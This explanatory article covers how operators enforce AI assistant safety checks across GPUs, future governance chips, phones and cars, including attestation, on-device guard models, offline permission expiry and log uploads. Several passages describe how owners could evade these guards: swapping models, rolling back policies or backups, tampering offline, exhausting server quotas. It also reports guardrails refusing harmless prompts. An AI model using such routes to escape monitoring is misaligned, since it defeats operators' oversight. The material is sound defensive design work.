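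Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for NVIDIA, built a system called WarpGuard to detect this. Before the program runs, engineers prepare a map of the permitted moves from one block of code to the next. WarpGuard records the program's moves on the CPU and the GPU, and a verifier looks for any that aren't on the map. Recording each of a GPU's thousands of threads separately would produce far too many records. The threads run in groups of 32 that normally carry out the same instruction together, so WarpGuard makes one record per group.

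The system also records which kernel the CPU starts at each point, and with how many threads. This record is meant to catch an attacker who replaces one approved program with another. In the paper's example, a robot runs a different model in place of its obstacle detector and usually reports a clear path. Every file is on the approved list, so checking hashes alone would miss the swap.

In a test on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar machines, the verifier detected a copy of the known GPU attack. Recording made eight AI models run 1.9 to 6.9 times slower with one record per function, and 15.5 to 120 times slower with one record per block of code. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, and the researchers suggest that future GPUs could do this work in hardware.

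The prototype collects the CPU's records but doesn't check them, and a person has to compare the list of started kernels with the permitted ones. Its security also depends on the operating system and the GPU's driver, and NVIDIA fixed serious flaws in that driver in 2026. Even a slowdown of 1.9 times would nearly double the number of chips needed to run the assistant's GPU cluster at the same capacity. An operator might accept that slowdown for a small guard model or for a sample of requests.

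Run-time attestation covers only the path through the code. A guard model follows the same path whether it scores a request just below the threshold or just above it, so the verifier would accept both runs.

### Attackers with physical access

These designs protect mainly against hostile software, including the cloud provider's own, and against someone who intercepts or alters data on the connection between CPU and GPU. By default, they do not withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. Gu and colleagues note that the threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip and attacks that only stop the service. Schambach and colleagues exclude side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing.

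How much this matters depends on who holds the hardware. A cloud provider's guards and locked rooms make a physical attack on the assistant's servers unlikely, though the operator then relies on those precautions as well as on the chip. Manifold's customers have less reason for confidence, because the machines belong to strangers who have all the time they need to attempt an attack. Manifold ties each virtual machine to the internet address where it first started. This makes the virtual machine harder to copy elsewhere but doesn't stop an owner from examining the hardware.

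Attackers can also exploit flaws that undermine attestation without physical access. Gu and colleagues list published weaknesses in both SEV-SNP and TDX, and an attacker who breaks into the confidential VM also defeats the GPU's protection. They had to reconstruct much of the H100's design from intercepted messages and patents because NVIDIA keeps most of the relevant firmware closed. Trusting a valid signature from such a chip therefore means trusting firmware that few outsiders have been able to examine.

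### Building rules into the chip

Some researchers want future accelerators to enforce rules themselves, even against their owners. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which would place each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could block or encrypt them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator.

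The design's main purpose is to verify international agreements on AI. The secure processor could limit the total computation in a training run, require a valid licence, or require a standard safety evaluation during training. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that only other such chips could use them, under set rules. An operator could then attach its rules to the assistant's weights, and the same rules would apply to a copy on another company's compliant accelerator. This comes close to identical permissions on all hardware, but every chip maker would have to adopt the design. The processor would also be much better at counting operations and checking signatures than at judging text. The operator would still need a guard model to decide whether a request is an attempt to track a former partner, and that model's scores would still vary between chips.

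A mechanism that can stop a chip also gives power to whoever writes the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor accept a rule change only if a set number of authorised parties sign it. The processor might require an update every three months and stop the chip if none arrived. To keep the rules from getting ever stricter, owners could always return to a permanently approved minimum, such as a limit on cluster size. Ansari doubts that this settles the political problem, since many states would refuse to depend on chips that others can switch off.

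The technology is years away. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they don't know whether it can be secure enough without making chips much slower or more expensive. In 2024 they were working on a demonstration made from ordinary parts, for under $5,000 a unit. It was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated FlexHEG as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four levels, for ideas that are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari gave the same rating to TEEs that could satisfy a regulator about work on AI accelerators, although simpler versions are already on sale. Ansari cites an estimate that metering computation on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had the feature. Ansari also argues against making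 absolute protection from tampering the standard. For a treaty, it may be enough that inspectors can detect tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with seals and cameras. Today, an operator that runs an assistant on GPUs and TPUs has to work with the attestation those chips already offer.

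## Phones, vehicles and other devices that work offline

A phone that works offline already holds the assistant's weights, the guard model and the rules, so an operator can't withhold the weights as it can from a server that fails attestation. The phone's owner can skip updates, keep it offline for weeks or try to alter the app. There is no gateway to catch a check the phone misses, and the guard model has to share memory with the assistant and every other app. Cars, cameras and other edge devices have similar problems.

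The operator can ship its own model, as in the tenancy example, or use the one that comes with the phone's operating system. That choice determines who supplies most of the checks.

### Models that come with the phone

Apple's Foundation Models framework gives apps access to a language model with about three billion weights. In *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, Apple says its guardrails screen the model's input and output. Input includes the app's instructions, the user's prompts and any tool calls. When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error and must decide what to tell the user.

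An app can relax these guardrails for some tasks. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee recommends a permissive setting that turns them off for work such as summarising news articles, but warns that the model may still refuse. The setting covers only plain text. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a snooker app's developer reports that questions about the player Judd Trump set off the default guardrails. The permissive setting solved this for plain text, but the guardrails still blocked the questions when the app asked for structured data, such as the fields of a player card.

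Apple leaves developers to handle the risks specific to their apps. The talk recommends safety instructions, care when adding user text to prompts, and extra measures such as a list of forbidden words or a purpose-built classifier. Apple's licence also requires developers to "maintain reasonable guardrails", according to Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*. The assistant's operator would have to write its own check for attempts to track a former partner.

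On Android, apps reach Google's model through AICore, a system service that runs the model and keeps it up to date. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes safety checks on input and output as part of AICore and mentions no setting that turns them off, but Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps. AICore answers an app only while that app is in the foreground, and returns an error if the app sends too many requests. An operator that used Gemini Nano as its guard model would have to treat such an error as a failed check. The operator also couldn't replace AICore's filters if someone bypassed them. NCC Group expects closed designs to slow the response to incidents in this way.

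Apple and Google both supply different models to different phones. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three model versions, for system versions 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0, so a customer who puts off an update keeps the old model. In 2026 Apple also announced a 20-billion-weight model that uses one to four billion weights at a time and runs only on Apple's most capable chips. Google lists three versions of Gemini Nano for different phones. Samsung's Galaxy S25 can use Gemini Nano to summarise or rewrite text, but it isn't on Google's list of phones with direct access to the model. An assistant with its own tools would need that access.

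An operator that relied on both companies would have at least six models to test. Running the release gate's 1,700 safety prompts in four languages on six models would produce 40,800 answers per round. Fine-tuning adds more work. An app can adjust Apple's model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, but Apple (2025) says developers must retrain adapters for each new version of the model.

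On an unsupported device, the app gets neither Apple's model nor its guardrails. It can offer a simpler feature, use a server or run its own model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models*, an app can run an open-source model on the device through the same programming interface. But Apple documents the guardrail setting as part of its own system model, so an operator shouldn't assume it covers a replacement model. For unsupported Android phones, Google suggests sending requests to a larger Gemini model in the cloud.

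Software updates can change which requests a device's guardrails block. In an early beta of Apple's framework, one developer found that the guardrails blocked "What is the capital of France?" but allowed the same question about Gondor and Westeros. The next beta answered both. In *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, a developer complains of a "huge number" of refusals of harmless prompts after the 26.4 update. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, another reports that a working request began to fail around the release of 26.5. Apple lists no new model version for 26.5, so the guardrails may have changed while the model stayed the same.

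These complaints come from individual developers, and people whose apps work have little reason to post. They are still a good reason to log the exact system version as well as the model version. The operator should also repeat its tests under each language and region setting it supports, because Apple uses different guardrail models for different languages and an Apple employee says the phone's locale affects the guardrail's result.

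### Guard models small enough for a phone

An operator that ships its own four-billion-parameter model has to ship a guard too, but most guards need a server. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guards have one to nine billion parameters and take seconds to run on a CPU.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers a guard model with 0.8 billion weights for edge devices and other uses where speed matters, and a four-billion-weight version for borderline cases. The smaller version's weights would take up about 0.4 gigabytes in INT4. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) cites an experiment in which a pruned and quantised Llama Guard ran in real time on phone CPUs.

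*MobileGrail* (2026) reports detailed measurements from an actual phone chip. Its guard watches an agent that operates the phone by reading the screen and pressing buttons. The researchers ran two versions on Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite, using llama.cpp and the chip's NPU, and called a cloud model from the same device for comparison:

| Guard | Median time per check | Memory used on the phone |
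|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B, 4-bit | 4.70 seconds | 3.67 gibibytes |
| LFM2.5-VL 1.6B | 5.64 seconds | 1.10 gibibytes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 5.11 seconds, including the network | None for the model |

The local guards are about as fast as the cloud model, and the screen's contents never leave the phone. But the larger guard uses about 3.9 gigabytes, nearly twice as much as the weights of the assistant it would guard take up. If an agent needed a check at each of ten steps, the checks alone would take about 47 seconds.

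Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. The researchers trained the guard to give shorter reasons for its verdicts, which cut the average time by 19.4%. In BF16, this version scored 72.8% on EIR, a performance measure where higher is better. Quantisation lowered EIR by at most 1.4 points. The BF16 version also had a false-positive rate of 14.3%, which means it objected to about one harmless case in seven. That would annoy many customers enough to make them look for a way to turn it off.

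Older and cheaper phones will usually be slower than the Snapdragon 8 Elite. The operator can choose a guard that fits the weakest phone it supports, or give better phones a better guard and accept that the check differs between phones. A linear probe takes almost no memory, but in practice the operator would have to ship its own engine to use one.

### Enforcing rules without a connection

An offline phone can't ask a server whether a permission still holds, so it has to carry the answer with it:

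1. While the phone is online, the operator's server sends it a policy with a number, a list of permissions and an expiry date, and signs the whole. The app checks the signature, so changing a permission or the date makes the policy invalid.
2. The app remembers the highest policy number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. Otherwise the owner could bring back policy 15 after policy 17 had withdrawn a permission. The app has to keep this number outside the phone's ordinary backups, because restoring an old backup would restore the old number as well.
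3. Before each tool call, the app checks the permission and the expiry date. An owner might turn back the clock, so the app also stores the latest time it has seen and stops if the clock shows an earlier one. A policy can also expire after a set number of uses, which needs no clock.
4. The app writes each decision to a local log protected by a hash chain.
5. When the phone reconnects, the app requests a signed statement from the phone maker's attestation service, such as Google's Play Integrity or Apple's App Attest. The statement gives the server evidence that it is dealing with the genuine app. Without a valid statement, the server issues no new policy, and the old one runs out.
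6. The phone uploads its log. The server checks that the new records follow on from the last one it received, then sends the current policy.

The app should reject old versions of its model and guard files in the same way, since an owner could otherwise reinstall a guard with a known weakness. After a fresh installation, the app has no policy number to compare with, so it has to fetch a policy before it starts the local model.

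In the tenancy example, the phone allowed the email under policy 15 but had not yet sent it. When the phone reconnects, the app should check the email again under policy 17. With this second check, withdrawing a permission stops every action that still needs the network, but not those the phone can complete alone, such as the file search.

This design works well against careless owners but poorly against skilled ones. The attestation describes the phone only when it reconnects, so an owner could alter the app while offline and restore the original before reconnecting. An owner could also restore a backup made just after the last upload, which would erase any records created since then. The server would detect no gap, because it has only the records uploaded to it. None of these steps stops someone with full control of the phone from running the weights in another program.

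### How long a permission should last offline

Without an expiry date, a phone that connects once a week can keep a revoked permission for up to seven days. One that its owner deliberately keeps offline can keep it indefinitely. If a phone connects every G days and each policy lasts E days, then

longest delay before a revocation takes effect = the smaller of E and G

When E is shorter than G, the function also stops working for G − E days between connections. For a phone that connects weekly:

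| Policy lasts | Longest delay | Average delay | Days a week without the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 0 |
| 3 days | 3 days | 15 hours | 4 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 1.7 hours | 6 |

The averages assume that revocations happen at random times and count the delay as zero if the permission has already expired.

Permissions that expire after 24 hours do not interrupt use on a phone that connects every night, but they stop the function for anyone offline longer than a day. If 100,000 customers connect only once a week and the operator revokes ten permissions in that week, a 24-hour expiry prevents about 34 days of unauthorised access in total compared with a seven-day expiry, but it also blocks 600,000 days of legitimate use.

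That drawback is far too great for searching one's own files, but may be acceptable for unlocking a shared building. So the operator should give each permission its own expiry date. Permission to search files could last a month and permission to unlock the door could last a day, while payments could require a connection every time.

### When stopping is the greater danger

If the guard fails, refusing to send an email does little harm. But suppose the operator puts the assistant in a car, where it can also change the route and switch on the demister, and the guard crashes in a tunnel as the windscreen fogs up. If the car follows the data centre's rule and refuses every request without a verdict from the guard, the driver has to take a hand off the wheel and look for the demister button.

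The operator can avoid this by letting a short list of fixed commands skip the guard. The list should include only things the driver can already do by hand, so an attacker who crashes the guard on purpose gains little.

The problem is harder if a model helps to drive. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car would travel about 144 metres while a guard took 4.7 seconds to check an action. Steering and braking need a much faster and simpler check, such as a limit on the steering angle at a given speed. If that check fails, cutting off the steering could cause a crash, so the car needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the failed part, such as slowing down and stopping in a safe place. An expired policy should never interrupt a journey, though it could switch off optional functions at the next stop.

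Requiring identical checks doesn't work if the requirement also covers what happens when a check fails. A car and a data centre can share a written rule, for example that a failed check must lead to the least dangerous state available, but that state is usually a refusal in the data centre and often something else in a moving car. A rule this loose could be used to excuse almost anything after an accident, so the operator has to write down each device's fallback in advance and test it.

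### The same checks, fewer abilities or a server

Running the same checks on the phone as in the data centre keeps every feature available offline, but the checks must be small enough to run on the least powerful phone and must keep working even if the owner tampers with them.

Giving the phone fewer abilities is simpler. For example, a rule that the offline assistant can't make payments needs no guard model and works the same way on every chip. But this kind of rule doesn't prevent harmful text, and customers lose the feature even when their request is harmless.

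*Sending risky requests to a server* gives them the strongest check, as long as the phone has a connection. But the server may apply different safety settings from the phone. Google's tools let an app on an Apple device use Apple's local model or Gemini in the cloud, and Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference* describes Apple's guardrails as "roughly equivalent" to Gemini's safety settings. Compression and hardware can also differ between one company's models. Apple compressed its 2025 device model to 2 bits per weight and its server model to 3.56. The most capable of its 2026 server models runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud, and the others run on Apple's own chips. Each version needs its own refusal tests, as Li and colleagues argue for compressed models in general.

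An app may be unable to use a server even when it has a connection. In *I did well on iOS a decade ago*, an Apple engineer explains that apps can use the device model without limit, but only developers who meet certain criteria can use Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. The developer of an app with more than two million first-time downloads had no access. Apple also plans usage limits for its server models, including when other companies' apps use them. If an app can't pass a risky request to the server, it should refuse the request or ask the customer to wait. If it answered locally instead, someone could deliberately use up the limit to avoid the server's check.

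The handover also depends on the phone detecting which requests are risky. Suppose a small local guard flags 90% of harmful requests and the server blocks 95% of those it receives. Together they block 85.5%, while a gateway that received every request would block 95%. Sorting requests by action avoids this loss, because if every email has to go through the server, the phone doesn't need to identify the dangerous ones.

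For the tenancy assistant, a mix of server and on-phone checks is probably best. The server checks outgoing emails, since sending them needs a connection anyway, while file search stays on the phone, where a small guard checks it. If a customer asks the offline assistant to search old emails for a former partner's new address, the local guard will sometimes miss the request. The customer could search the same emails by hand, which limits the extra harm, but the assistant may piece together clues that a person would overlook.

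Private requests are often the hardest for a guard to judge, so a handover may send the operator exactly what a customer most wants to keep on the phone. Splitting the model so that the phone sends internal numbers instead of text doesn't solve this, because research cited by Li and colleagues reconstructed private prompts from such numbers. Apple says that Private Cloud Compute never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) lists outside evidence on part of the system, an Ernst & Young report on the controls over its provisioning for the year to April 2026.

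### Whether the phone should upload its log

Many people choose a local model because they don't want a company to have a record of their requests. Google built AICore to keep no record of inputs or outputs, so a log exists only if the app writes one. Uploading that log later would remove much of the privacy benefit, because the operator's staff, an intruder or a court could then read it. Uploading only a score, without the text, can still mislead them. For example, a request could score high for tracking a former partner when it came from a victim asking how to avoid being followed.

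An operator needs some evidence that its checks are running on phones it can't inspect, and it can get much of this from totals. Suppose customers send 100,000 requests on each of two phone models, and the guard blocks 500 on one and none on the other. The guard has very probably stopped working on the second model, and the operator can tell without seeing any customer's records. Each phone can upload daily counts by phone model, guard version and verdict, and keep the individual records in case the customer wants to dispute a decision.

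Totals won't help the operator investigate a person who misuses the assistant, since that person is unlikely to hand over the records. But the same person could also erase them before a compulsory upload, so collecting everyone's records would expose honest customers more reliably than determined abusers. The privacy argument is therefore the stronger one for most uses of a personal phone. It carries less weight when other people bear the risk, as with a company vehicle or an app that unlocks a shared building, and the operator can then reasonably require a record of each decision to be uploaded if it tells users before they switch the function on.
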